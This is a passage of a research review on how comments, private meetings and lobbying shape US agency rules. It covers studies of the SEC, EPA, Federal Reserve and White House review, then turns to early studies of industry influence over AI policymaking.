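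A fall in share prices is better evidence of harm than a textual match, because investors who lose money have a reason to judge the rule carefully. It also provides the definite, checkable standard of the public interest that Carpenter and Moss ask of anyone who alleges capture. Protecting investors is part of the SEC's job, so a fall in share prices is a reasonable sign that a governance rule got worse. The evidence about cause is weaker, because companies whose letters were cited may differ from the rest in ways that make their shares react differently to the same rule. For instance, companies with weak governance have more to lose when the SEC drops a restraint on managers, whoever persuaded it.

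The same test wouldn't work for an AI safety rule, because a laxer rule could raise the developer's share price while making an accident more likely, and most of the people an accident might hurt don't own shares in the developer.

### An advantage that exists before anyone comments

All these methods start from the proposal and look for later changes. Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker (2026), in *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, also compared commenters' positions with the proposal. They used a language model to read more than 65,000 letters on 417 rules that the SEC proposed between 1995 and 2024. The SEC asks the public specific questions in its proposals, and the researchers matched each answer to its question, which gave them about 395,000 positions.

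Firms agreed with the SEC's proposed text 64% of the time, and retail investors (ordinary people who invest their own money) agreed 39% of the time. On the same question, firms were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average commenter to agree with the proposal. For provisions that the SEC adopted, the firms' advantage in the final outcome was only about 1.2 points, so most of their advantage already existed when the comment period opened.

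Retail investors did best when the SEC dropped a provision. They were then about 7 points more likely than average to be on the winning side, while firms were about 8.8 points less likely. The researchers argue that rewriting a proposal is legally risky, so an agency that meets strong opposition often finds it easier to drop the provision. This gives retail investors something like a veto, but little power to get a provision they want. When at least 80% of firms took one side and at least 80% of retail investors took the other, retail investors were about 4.4 points less likely to get their way.

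Downing and colleagues found a small advantage at adoption and Du and colleagues found a large one, but they counted different things. Du and colleagues looked at 49 important changes to governance rules, a subject on which managers and shareholders often want opposite things. Downing and colleagues looked at all the questions in 417 rules, including many on which the SEC adopted what it had proposed. Both results could be right if changes that matter a lot to companies are rare.

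Downing and colleagues also found that the SEC cited experts far more often than the experts' effect on final rules would predict. The SEC seems to use expert letters to justify rules even when it hasn't done what the experts asked. This is another reason to treat citations as a measure of a letter's usefulness to the agency rather than its influence.

The researchers don't claim to have proved capture. The match with the proposal may exist because firms persuaded the SEC before it published anything, for example in private meetings, or because the SEC agreed with them from the start.

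### Mass comment campaigns

A group with little money but many supporters can ask them all to send the same letter. Spangher and colleagues checked 10.8 million comments for duplicates and found that a fifth belonged to 424 clusters of at least 1,000 near-identical comments each. The Federal Communications Commission's 2017 proceeding on internet regulation, which they counted separately, drew about 25 million comments. Most came from form-letter campaigns, and some were fraudulent.

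Agencies read the letters sent in letter-writing campaigns but seldom make the requested changes. Researchers at the GW Regulatory Studies Center compared 720 campaigns with 417 comments from companies and organisations on EPA rules proposed between 2012 and 2016. The EPA acknowledged about 80% of each, but it referred to the average organisation's comment 14 times and the average campaign only three times. Across five features of the rules, such as deadlines and the list of regulated companies, the actual changes matched the requested ones 42% of the time for organisations and 26% for campaigns.

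That gap doesn't prove that the EPA undervalued the public. Most campaigns by supporters of regulation demanded stricter rules, while regulated companies often asked for more time or less paperwork, which may be easier to grant. The average campaign letter was also only 223 words long. A letter that short can show that people care about a rule, but it can't help a drafter much in choosing between two ways of measuring a pollutant.

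The financial evidence is similar. Du and colleagues excluded more than 400,000 form letters from their main sample. Nearly 98% of those letters favoured shareholders, and the SEC was less likely to cite them than to cite unique letters.

Pressure campaigns may work better through politicians than directly on agencies. Judge-Lord, another of Carpenter's co-authors, found little evidence in *Chapter 3 Policy Influence* that campaigns made lobbying more successful. But members of Congress were much more likely to get involved in rules that attracted large campaigns, and coalitions with more members of Congress were more likely to win, according to *Chapter 5 Conclusion* of the same work. The campaigns could have brought the members in, or the same news coverage could have attracted both. Local knowledge doesn't seem to guarantee success either. In a random sample of 182 rulemakings for *Chapter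 4 The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, community groups fighting pollution and tribal governments were among the organisations least likely to get the policies they wanted.

Smaller groups may have more influence if they ally with different kinds of organisations. Dwidar's research, described in a Niskanen Center interview, found that such coalitions do change policy. Carpenter and colleagues note that only some coalitions seem to have this influence, including those with more resources, so smaller groups still need money even when they have allies.

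### What stands in the way of proving a cause

Rules change a great deal between proposal and publication, and much of the change has no obvious connection to comments. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* (2026) compared 954 proposals with their final versions and found that only 32% of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. Agencies also added about 6,700 new obligations. With so many changes, some will match a commenter's request by chance.

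How much a rule appears to have changed also depends on how researchers compare the texts. Leahey's software compared the grammatical structure of sentences, so it could count a thoroughly reworded obligation as removed. Fan and Yao compared texts by similarity and found that fewer than 2% of obligations disappeared. But when they checked their software against human readers, it was poor at distinguishing a change in wording from a change in what a company must do. A researcher who confuses the two will overstate or understate commenters' influence.

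Fan and Yao found that the EPA revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the rest. The comments may not have caused this difference, because controversial rules attract more comments and may also need more revision for other reasons. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the link between comments and revisions was weaker, and the data were consistent with no link at all.

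Fan and Yao found comments on only 684 of 12,243 proposed obligations. Even if the EPA had revised all 684, they would have made up only about 11% of the revised obligations. The true number with comments was probably higher, because more than half of the EPA's comments exist only as attached files, from which Fan and Yao recovered a sample, and organisations are especially likely to send their comments that way. Still, much of the revision seems likely to have come from other sources, such as the White House's review, fear of lawsuits or the staff's own second thoughts.

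The staff's anticipation of objections is harder to deal with than missing data. Suppose the staff drafting the rule on reporting AI incidents want a 3-day deadline but propose 15 days because they expect developers to sue over 3. The developers write in support, and the final rule keeps the 15-day deadline. Any method that looks for changes between the proposed and final rules would give the developers a score of zero, although the staff chose the deadline out of fear of their reaction.

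Conversely, an agency that wants 15 days could propose 3, wait for complaints, and then give way. The developers would appear to have won 12 days that the agency had always meant to give them. Du and colleagues reject this explanation for their results because investors would have expected a staged retreat, so share prices would not have moved when the SEC announced it. This is a good argument if everybody recognized the plan. It is less convincing if only the agency knew about it, since the announcement would then surprise investors even if the letters had changed nothing.

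Commenters can also anticipate an agency's decisions. A developer with experienced lawyers knows which requests the agency can lawfully grant and may skip the rest. Its high success rate would then reflect how well it predicts agencies. A new safety group that asks for everything it believes in will have a lower rate, even if the agency treats both fairly.

Finally, better comments may deserve more influence. If a developer proves that a proposed test doesn't measure the danger it is meant to, the agency should drop the test. Wealthy organisations can pay for more such proof, so even a fair agency would agree with them more often. Controlling for quality, as Du and colleagues did, helps only as far as a language model can measure quality, and a letter can sound expert but be wrong. If money affects rules because it buys better letters, as Carpenter and colleagues believe, controlling for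 quality removes the effect they want to measure. Their finding is compatible both with rules that improved because of good evidence and with rules that became one-sided because only one side could afford evidence.

A convincing test would need something like random selection of the comments an agency receives. Without that, the best evidence probably comes from comparing many methods with different flaws. Most of them suggest that businesses or wealthier commenters have an advantage, but they can't establish how much of it is undeserved.

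### From banks and pollution to AI

The advantage of technical expertise is the part of this evidence most likely to apply to AI. Drafters of AI rules depend on technical arguments at least as much as financial regulators do, and large developers can pay for plenty of them. A pension fund can read a company's published accounts before it writes to the SEC, whereas a safety group has no comparable information about an unreleased model. This suggests the advantage could be larger in AI than in finance.

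Finance also has wealthy groups on both sides. In Du and colleagues' sample, three-quarters of letters from institutional investors favoured shareholders, as did nearly all letters from labour unions, which look after large pension funds. No comparable group with money at stake speaks for the possible victims of an AI accident. Some AI safety groups have donors and skilled staff, but they have less incentive to keep commenting on dull technical rules than an investor with billions of dollars in the market.

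But developers won't always agree with one another. The Dodd-Frank Act limited the fees that large banks could charge on debit card payments and exempted banks with under $10 billion in assets. As Carpenter and colleagues recount, small banks feared that the limit would become the normal price for everyone. Their association asked the Federal Reserve to make the card networks keep separate fees for exempt banks, but the Federal Reserve didn't do so. A small AI developer could have the same trouble if a rule exempts it from tests that large developers must run, but its customers come to expect those tests anyway. A study that put all developers in one "business" category would miss this conflict.

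The size of any effect is much harder to generalize, because agencies differ so much. In Leahey's data, 57% of proposed obligations survived at the Treasury and only 19% at the Department of the Interior. An average across financial or environmental rules is a poor guide to an agency that has written few rules of any kind. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes much of the US government's technical guidance on AI, issued only 6 proposed rules in the decade that Spangher and colleagues cover, compared with 5,548 from the EPA.

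The public comment procedure examined in all this research may not apply either, since agencies can publish AI guidance without a comment period. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, describe broad new limits on public participation even in ordinary rulemaking. Without a comment period, developers who talk to the drafters beforehand lose much less than outsiders, who lose the stage when they could still get a proposal dropped. Retail investors had the most success with the SEC's rules at that stage.

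## What do private meetings add to written comments?

Private meetings let companies talk to drafters before a proposal exists, when the drafters are still choosing between different kinds of rule. In the environmental and banking rules studied, industry had far more of this early contact than public-interest groups did. People and companies with early contact tended to do better than those without it. It is much less certain that the contact caused their success, because some studies only count contacts, and even those that also measure what changed can't rule out every other explanation.

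### Before the proposal

Industry had far more contact with the EPA than public-interest groups did before the agency proposed the 90 rules on toxic air pollution that Wagner and colleagues examined. The EPA issued these rules between 1994 and 2009, each for a different industry, such as boat manufacturing or coke ovens. Before publishing a proposal, it logged an average of 84 informal contacts with industry, including meetings, calls and letters, compared with nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public-interest groups. The agency's formal requests for information led to another 86 written communications with industry per rule.

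Industry also dominated the comment period, but by a much smaller margin. It filed about 35 comments per rule, while public-interest groups filed 2.4, a ratio of about 15 to one. The ratio for informal contacts before the proposal was 120 to one.

These figures measure contact, but Wagner and colleagues couldn't measure what the early contact changed, because companies were often talking to the EPA before it had a first draft to compare with the proposal. They could only measure changes after the proposal, and 83% of the significant ones weakened the rule. The EPA made those changes in response to comments, so they shouldn't be attributed to the 84 earlier contacts. The study also counted dropping any requirement, however minor, as weakening a rule, and the students who classified the changes often disagreed about some of the categories.

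Companies have a good reason to try to influence a rule before it is proposed. If a final rule departs too far from the proposal, a court may send the agency back for another round of comments, so the staff try to have the rule nearly finished when they publish the proposal. Wagner and colleagues quote a corporate official who spent about nine months writing a 300-page document for the EPA, containing a regulation, a preamble and technical data, before the agency had really started on its own draft. The official said that it had "a tremendous impact", but may have been biased after putting so much work into it.

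In *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, Krawiec (2013) found a similar imbalance in banking. The Volcker Rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act, limits banks' trading for their own profit and their investment in hedge funds and private equity funds. Krawiec read five agencies' meeting logs from the Act's passage in July 2010 to the proposed rule. Banks, their trade groups and their law firms accounted for about 93% of the contacts.

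In an early round of comments, before proposing anything, regulators received about 8,000 letters, 91% of which were nearly identical copies of one form letter. The number of letters would suggest that ordinary citizens dominated the discussion, but banks dominated the meetings.

Krawiec measured contact but left its effect on the rule to later research. The logs and letters also showed that financial companies agreed with one another more than press reports had suggested, so the regulators were hearing from many experts with roughly the same bias. In Krishna and Morgan's model, a second expert with the same bias adds nothing.

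In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, Yackee (2011) had to ask commenters by telephone about their early contact with officials to connect it with results. The study covered 19 transport rules that began with an advance notice, in which the agency describes how it might regulate and asks for comments before making a proposal. Of the 126 commenters who answered the question, 49 said they had also communicated with officials outside their written comment. Coders recorded whether the agency had moved toward more or less regulation and whether each commenter had asked for that direction. Commenters with private contact had an estimated 82% chance of getting the direction they wanted, compared with 58% for those without it.

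Yackee also examined whether private lobbying keeps rules off an agency's agenda. The agencies had withdrawn seven of the 19 rules, all of which a study of only final rules would miss. For the withdrawn rules, private contact was associated with a 41-percentage-point higher chance of getting the desired result, compared with 18 points for the 12 rules that the agencies finished. Yackee calls this difference only suggestive, because just 41 of the commenters had written about the withdrawn rules.

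The main result is an association between contact with officials and changes in the rules. The study covers 126 commenters but only 19 outcomes, because if an agency moved toward less regulation, everyone who had wanted less got the same score, whether or not they had called anybody. The evidence is therefore weaker than 126 separate outcomes would provide. People on the winning side were more likely to have talked to officials, but this could also happen if officials preferred to call people who agreed with them.

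Business supplied 31% of the people who reported one of these contacts, compared with 39% from state and federal government, and it rated its own contacts as the least influential. This seems to conflict with the EPA's logs, but the two studies counted different things. The EPA's logs, though incomplete, listed each recorded call and letter separately, whereas Yackee counted people who had been in touch at least once, so a lobbyist who met officials ten times counted the same as a professor who phoned them once. Drafters of road safety rules can also get expertise from state transport departments instead of car companies, while drafters who need to understand the chemistry of one industry's factories may have no comparable source outside that industry.

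### The debit card rule

A rule on debit card fees shows how much a drafter can decide before the comment period. The Dodd-Frank Act required the Federal Reserve Board to ensure that the fees banks earned on debit card payments were reasonable, but did not specify how. *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober, 2020) reports that the Board could have written standards for the card networks to use in judging whether the general level of fees was fair, or decided which costs banks could recover and let the networks set the fees. Merchants and consumer groups wanted a price cap as close to zero as possible.

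The staff chose a cap. They surveyed 131 banks about their costs in September and October 2010, then proposed a limit of 12 cents per payment, the median cost in the survey. Several of the Board's governors had doubts about setting prices at all and raised them at the meeting that approved the proposal. The Board then received about 11,000 comments, most of them form letters, and a bill to repeal the measure nearly passed the Senate. The Board raised the limit to about 21 cents, the cost at the survey's 80th percentile, but kept the cap.

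Before the public could comment, the staff had already decided to have a cap, which was a more basic decision than where to set it. A researcher who only compared the proposal with the final rule would miss that decision and would record a big win for the banks, because the limit rose by three-quarters. Having a cap was closer to what the merchants wanted than to what the banks wanted, so early decisions don't always favour the regulated industry.

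Even a good record of the meetings doesn't show whether the staff got an idea from them. Visa met the staff on August 5, 2010, about two weeks after the Act became law, and presented a study of what debit card programmes cost banks. The next month, the staff began their own survey of those costs. Perhaps the meeting gave them the idea, but economists who had to decide whether a fee was reasonable would probably have looked at costs anyway.

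Libgober argues that early meetings are valuable because they reach the staff writing a rule while they are still designing it. The three staff members who did much of the work on the debit card rule attended more than half of the meetings held while they were developing it, while Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve Board, attended one. Written comments arrive after the staff have spent months defending a design to themselves and their superiors. At the Federal Reserve, junior lawyers often read the comments first and sorted them by subject, so the people with the most control over the rule might see only a summary.

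### Meetings and share prices

Libgober tested this explanation with 904 meeting logs that the Federal Reserve published between 2010 and 2018. Listed companies had 614 meetings while staff were developing rules, 643 during comment periods and 117 after the rules were final. About 45% of these meetings took place before there was a proposal to compare with the final rule.

Libgober found the minute when each of 52 proposals was announced and followed share prices for the next three hours. Libgober mainly compared companies that had met the staff beforehand with their most similar competitors that had not lobbied, matching them by size, political spending, the number of lawyers among their managers and directors, and the number of analysts who followed them. One good match was Zions and Fifth Third, both large regional American banks.

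When the proposals came out, shares rose in both the companies that had met the staff and their similar competitors, but the companies that had met the staff gained more. Half an hour after the announcement, their shares were up by about half a standard deviation of each share's normal half-hour movement, while the competitors' shares were up by a quarter to a third of one. The extra gain was worth between $1.5 billion and $5 billion in total, depending on how long after the announcement it was measured.

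Libgober compared commenters with their closest competitors after 37 final rules and found that the two groups' share prices moved almost identically. Three-quarters of the companies' comments on these rules had still won at least partial agreement to one of their first three requests, and companies that won something had better returns than those that won nothing. But if a bank persuades the Federal Reserve to delay a rule for everybody, its competitors gain too. Meetings may be a better place to ask for a change that helps only one company.

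The timing of a meeting may also matter. Libgober estimated that meetings during the comment period had a negative effect on returns after the final rule, but the estimates were much too uncertain to show that late meetings are useless or harmful.

The study measures contact and a change in what investors thought the companies were worth. It doesn't directly measure whether a meeting changed the rule, and Libgober calls the interpretation that it did plausible but speculative. A higher share price also doesn't mean that the public lost. In Du and colleagues' study of corporate governance, a fall in share prices indicated harm because the rules were supposed to protect shareholders. Banking rules are also supposed to protect customers and taxpayers, so what is good for a bank's shareholders may or may not be good for the public.

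### At White House review

Contact is easier to study at the end of the process, because by then the agency has written a complete draft. OIRA has to log its meetings with outsiders about the rules it reviews. In 2011 the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that wants stronger public protections, used those logs to compare rules with and without meetings. According to the group's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, rules with meetings were 29% more likely to change during review. Industry representatives made up 65% of meeting participants, and public-interest representatives 12%.

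This count measures contact and whether a rule changed, but it doesn't show that the meetings caused the changes. The changes can also be very small. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, note that earlier research on lobbying at this stage relied on the White House's own yes-or-no record, in which even a change of punctuation could count. Two earlier academic studies that used this record did not conclude that lobbying drove the changes.

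Haeder and Yackee identified 1,526 final rules that the White House reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011, only 126 of which had attracted lobbying at that stage. For the rules with lobbying, they used plagiarism-detection software to compare the draft the agency had submitted with the final rule it published. The typical rule changed by 11%, and one changed by 86%. Each additional group that lobbied was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change, and each additional meeting with only industry present was associated with 2.3 points more.

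The draft already contained the agency's response to public comments, so the comparison leaves out changes the agency made because of those comments. In one example, drug companies lobbied over a Food and Drug Administration rule, and one group submitted a document asking for a delay that would affect a common asthma drug. The final rule gave the drug an extra year. No public-interest group lobbied on the rule.

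In another example, the union for judges who hear social security cases met White House officials. Many of its members had already objected, in public comments, to a plan that took control of hearing schedules away from the judges, but the draft sent to the White House still included it. The final rule reduced the plan to a three-year pilot programme and dropped a minimum number of cases per year. The meeting may have succeeded where the comments had failed, or White House staff may have disliked the plan for their own reasons.

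The software measured how much of a rule's text changed, but not whether the rule became stricter or laxer. Adding a long safety requirement could get the same score as removing one. Haeder and Yackee left the direction of the changes to future research, so their result doesn't show that lobbying at the White House weakens rules.

They also found no statistically clear link between change and meetings at which only public-interest groups were present. The estimate was about 5 percentage points per meeting, more than twice the estimate for industry, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, quite possibly because there were few such meetings. The Center for Progressive Reform takes this result as a sign that the White House is less receptive to public-interest groups. The data are compatible with the White House ignoring these groups, but also with its listening to them more than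 to industry.

### After the final rule

Private negotiation can continue after a rule is published, when a company asks the agency to reconsider it or challenges it in court. Settlement talks are confidential, and fewer groups take part in them. Wagner and colleagues describe a rule on wood preserving that attracted 267 commenters, only three of whom went to court. Two environmental groups that had won some points in the rulemaking did not join the litigation, which then undercut those points.

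The EPA revised about 70% of the air pollution rules at least once after they were final. Those rules went through an average of five revisions each, mostly without another comment period. The records seldom show who asked for the changes. Public-interest groups had almost no contact with the EPA before it proposed rules, but the formal challenges that Wagner and colleagues could identify were less one-sided. Industry alone challenged nine rules, public-interest groups alone challenged four, and both challenged another seven.

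### Do contested rules explain the results?

Contested rules may attract more meetings, just as they attract more comments, and may also change more for reasons unrelated to the meetings. Meetings and changes would then be correlated even if no meeting had influenced a rule.

This effect alone could produce the Center for Progressive Reform's finding that rules with meetings were 29% more likely to change. Suppose that 90% of contested rules and 60% of uncontested ones change during White House review, whether or not anybody holds a meeting. If 80 of 100 rules with meetings are contested, 84 of the 100 change, or 84%. If 100 of 600 rules without meetings are contested, 390 of the 600 change, or 65%. The rules with meetings are then 29% more likely to change.

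The air pollution rules contain a hint that something like this happens. The more comments industry filed on a rule, the more changes the EPA made to weaken it, as a theory of industry influence would predict. But the EPA also made more weakening changes when public-interest groups filed more comments, and those groups were presumably not asking for weaker rules. Wagner and colleagues explain this by noting that the two kinds of comments increase together. If so, the number of comments from either side partly measures how contested the rule is.

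Haeder and Yackee tried to correct for the problem with a two-step model. The first step predicted which rules would attract lobbying, from facts such as economic importance, length of review and the department responsible. The second used that prediction to adjust the estimates for the lobbied rules. The results were similar without the adjustment, which is mildly reassuring.

But this adjustment addresses differences between rules with some lobbying and rules with none, while the main results compare rules with more lobbying to rules with less. A rule that brings 20 groups to the White House is probably more contested than one that brings two. Haeder and Yackee also controlled for the rule's length, its economic importance and how often the White House had reviewed it, but none of these fully measures how contested it was. They acknowledge that the association may not be causal.

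Yackee recorded the direction of each change in a study of transport rules, and found that changes tended to favour the people who had talked to officials. Conflict over a rule might explain why an agency changed its plans, but not why the changes favoured those people. The result held when Yackee controlled for each rule's importance and complexity. However, officials may have sought out people they agreed with.

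Libgober's comparison best accounts for some rules being more contested than others, because it compares companies affected by the same rule. But those companies can still differ in how much the rule would hurt them. Two banks with the same size, political budget and number of lawyers, for example, can earn very different amounts from debit cards. A bank that expects a rule to hurt it badly has the most reason to ask for a meeting. If the proposal is milder than investors had feared, that bank's shares will also rise the most, no matter who persuaded the staff to soften it.

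This objection is weakened by the fact that companies that comment on a rule presumably also have more at stake than those that don't, yet they did no better than their closest competitors when the final rule came out. That may be because a final rule usually contains less news than a proposal, so share prices had less to react to. Early meetings seem more likely than not to have helped some of the companies that attended them, but the benefit could be well below the billions of dollars in the comparison.

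### Why there is so little data on meetings

Anyone can look up the comments on a rule in its docket, but US agencies generally don't have to record private contacts that take place before they propose a rule. The EPA chose to log many of its contacts. The financial agencies began publishing their logs in 2010, after people had accused them of being too close to the banks, and a 1993 presidential order requires the White House to keep its records. Yackee had no such logs for the transport rules, so he relied on what commenters remembered and were willing to say.

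This limits how far the findings apply. The financial agencies were under unusual public suspicion, and the banks had unusually large sums at stake. Agencies that keep no logs may have more or fewer private meetings, and their dockets don't show which.

The logs that do exist also omit much of what a researcher needs. The Federal Reserve listed the people at each meeting in detail, but its descriptions of what they said were vague and often didn't name the rule under discussion. Libgober had to work out the rule from dates and key phrases, and could match only 770 of the 904 logs to one.

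## What do studies of AI policymaking show?

Studies of AI policymaking have begun to show what evidence commenters give US agencies and which channels companies seem to use, but not whose input changed the text of a rule. Tran and colleagues counted the sources that commenters cited in federal dockets on AI, and found that businesses cite less evidence than most other organisations do. Wei and colleagues interviewed policy experts, and Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of corporate influence in news reports. The interviews and news reports mostly describe influence outside the docket.

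### Evidence in public comments

Tran and colleagues wanted to look more directly at information capture, in which companies gain control of a rule through technical information. They searched the Federal Register for dockets on AI and kept 40, from ten agencies, that had led to a government response such as guidance or a report. Some dockets held proposed rules, and others held only requests for information.

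These dockets drew 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, along with near-identical letters and files without usable text, which left 2,664. Individuals wrote about 80% of the short comments, and most of the rest were form letters. Dropping short comments makes sense in a study of citations, because they seldom contain any. But the results describe only about a fifth of the comments, and individuals who write several pages are not typical of those who comment. The short comments also bear on information capture, because agency staff still have to deal with them and most came from individuals.

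A language model then extracted the citations. In a test on comments that people had already labelled, it found 81% to 90% of the marked passages, depending on the kind of passage. The full set contained 26,540 citations, more than half of them to websites.

In this sample, comments twice as long had about 2.4 times as many citations, so Tran and colleagues compared commenters at equal length. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, and a university comment of the same length had nearly ten. The table shows how many citations each group made for each citation by a business.

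| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Government sources | Legal sources | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59 | 1.19 | 1.52 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 | 2.55 |
| Government | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84 | 1.63 |
| Trade association | 1.67 | 1.13 | 2.29 | 3.33 | 1.73 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Some of these ratios are very uncertain. For example, research articles are the only kind of source that universities clearly cited more than businesses did.

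Comparing comments at equal length could hide an advantage, because companies can pay for longer comments and more of them. The raw totals for research citations don't suggest that this happened. Businesses and trade associations cited 1,191 research works (748 and 443, respectively), while civil society groups and universities cited 2,448.

Trade associations usually represent businesses, but they cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and leave their associations to supply the legal and governmental evidence. If so, the figures for businesses alone understate how much documented evidence industry provides.

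The researchers didn't find that businesses cited their own work more than other commenters did, though they had also expected this, and an earlier study of public health consultations had found it. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them made 55% of the self-citations (2,093 of 3,817). Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

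About 16% of the research works that businesses cited were their own, compared with 40% for universities. These figures contradict the statement in the paper's discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often. However, 64% of the businesses' own research was in preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. The business figure comes from only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as a question for further study.

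### What a citation count leaves out

The study's main limitation is that it measures the evidence commenters supplied, not the effect of that evidence on any rule. Many of the consultations have not led to a regulation, so Tran and colleagues had no outcome to test. Even an agency's citation of a comment would not have shown that the comment affected the rule, since Love found that agencies make no change in response to most of the comments they cite.

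The amount of evidence an organisation supplies could be a very poor guide to its influence. Suppose a university sends an agency 20 pages with 40 references on why developers should repeat their safety tests after every change to a model. A developer replies that its engineers change the model too often for this. The reply has no references, because the evidence is in the developer's own records, but it may persuade the agency to drop the requirement. A citation count would still record 40 references for the university and none for the developer.

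A company can also achieve information capture by being the only one with the information, in which case it has nothing public to cite. Outsiders have to rely on published work, so a high citation count may partly reflect a commenter's lack of its own data. The study therefore counts against the idea that businesses swamp AI dockets with documented evidence, but it offers little evidence on whether drafters depend on facts that only developers have.

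The "business" category also includes any company that commented, whether or not it develops advanced models, so a firm that sells medical software counts the same as OpenAI. If most businesses cite little and a few large developers cite a lot, the average would not show the difference.

Tran and colleagues go beyond their data when they call civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning experts who widen the range of options a policymaker can consider. They base this on the groups' use of every kind of source. But a campaigner can cite many kinds of source in support of a single policy, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't record which options each comment endorsed.

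### What policy experts described

Wei and colleagues used interviews because most information about industry influence isn't public. They held 17 in January and February 2024, when neither the United States nor the EU was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI: two with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They showed interviewees a list of ways in which companies might influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most at the time.

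Interviewees described agenda-setting as important in 15 interviews, and advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners, in 13. They mentioned industry's influence over academic research in 10 interviews, and information management, mostly withholding important facts about AI systems, in 9.

Some of the agenda-setting would be hard to trace in the public record of a rulemaking. One British expert described workshops at which companies frame which harms from AI are most important. Others worried that drafters may treat companies' own safety policies, such as the one Anthropic published in 2023, as the starting point for a rule. Officials can also lose an argument with a company over technical details even when they are right about the policy. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to have these arguments, and compared them to debating the military about its own statistics.

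The count of 15 out of 17 shows how widely these experts shared a concern, but not that agenda-setting is more common or more effective than other kinds of influence. The list may have reminded people of things they wouldn't have raised themselves. Wei and colleagues didn't contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time, so the study has no current insider's account of what companies ask for in meetings. Several of the examples concern Congress, and lobbying there may work differently from lobbying the agency staff who draft rules.

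Most of the interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about how much influence it had.

Wei and colleagues cite a report that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. One of their interviewees pointed out that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year were with AI companies or their representatives. These figures support the experts' impression that industry has far more contact with policymakers than others do, but like the EPA's contact logs, they don't show what the contact achieved.

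### A hundred news articles

Birhane and colleagues listed 27 patterns of corporate capture, using earlier research on industries such as tobacco and oil as well as reports about AI. These include lobbying, private meetings, bribery, exaggerating what AI can do and complaining that rules are unfair. They looked for these patterns in 100 news articles and recorded 249 instances. The most common involved shaping public debate, followed by breaking existing laws or interpreting them in contentious ways.

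These counts can't show how common each pattern is in the world, partly because they depend on the mix of articles as well as on what companies did. The researchers drew 25 articles at random from a collection about capture that experts had put together and shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters articles from periods around the EU's negotiations over the AI Act and three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles and 3% of the Reuters ones, or about 12% of all 100. If the researchers had used 50 articles from each source, the same rates would have given about 21%.

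A larger sample of Reuters articles wouldn't solve the problem, because reporters can only write about what they find out. Suppose developers hold 100 private meetings with drafters in a year and face ten lawsuits. If reporters hear of every lawsuit but only two of the meetings, and write one article about each, lawsuits will look five times as common as meetings, although there were ten times as many meetings. The researchers may have added to this effect by keeping only articles with certain words in the title, including "antitrust" and the names of large technology companies, which probably favoured stories about legal disputes.

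Deciding what counted as an instance was also difficult. Two people labelled each article separately, and they chose exactly the same patterns for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled differences by discussion and dropped labels they couldn't agree on, but another pair of readers might have reached a different total.

Finally, the articles can't show whether the labelled conduct changed any rules, because the labels only describe the conduct, and there is no comparison with rules made without it. The label "Government adopting industry framing", for example, could apply to an official who repeats the claim that regulation harms competitiveness. The official may have believed this before meeting any company, so the label alone would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

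Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or identify its causes. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, but their evidence can't establish that it is one. The study is more useful as a checklist for investigators, who could look for each of its 27 patterns in the history of a single rule.

### Do the findings conflict?

The three studies agree more than they seem to. Information overload came up in only one of Wei and colleagues' interviews, where the example was the many industry comments on a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. This fits Tran and colleagues' finding that businesses don't supply unusually large amounts of evidence. The concern that companies withhold information also fits that finding, since a company that keeps its test results secret will not cite them in a public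 comment.

Businesses may cite little in public because they make their case in private. A company that can take a drafter through its test results in a meeting has less need to cite sources in its written comments. Other explanations are possible too. Academics cite sources out of habit, many companies have no research staff, and some may comment only to put their position on record. One test would be to compare companies that had met an agency about a docket with similar companies that hadn't. If those with meetings cited less, the private-meeting explanation would become more plausible. None of the three studies could make this comparison, because none connected individual companies' comments to their meetings.

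The researchers interpret the risk differently. Tran and colleagues think any danger of information capture through comments comes from a small set of organisations that keep citing themselves, rather than from industry as a whole. Birhane and colleagues see a broad effort by the largest AI companies, with help from governments. Both could be right, because Tran and colleagues' conclusion covers only public comments. Wei and colleagues' interviews give some reason to think the more important contact happens elsewhere, but they can't show how much that contact changes the rules.

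### From AI comments to final text

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have matched comments on AI to changes in a binding rule and compared businesses with other commenters. Such studies are difficult partly because policymakers often ask for views on AI without proposing any text, so researchers have no earlier version to compare with the result. The closest studies examine non-binding plans and reports.

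IAPP compared comments from 755 organisations with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan included several of their common requests, such as investment in AI education and in energy for data centres. It left out others, including federal privacy legislation and safeguards for high-risk uses, as well as copyright, which nearly all of the more than 9,000 individual commenters had raised. The plan made opposition to "woke AI" a top priority, though few organisations had asked for it.

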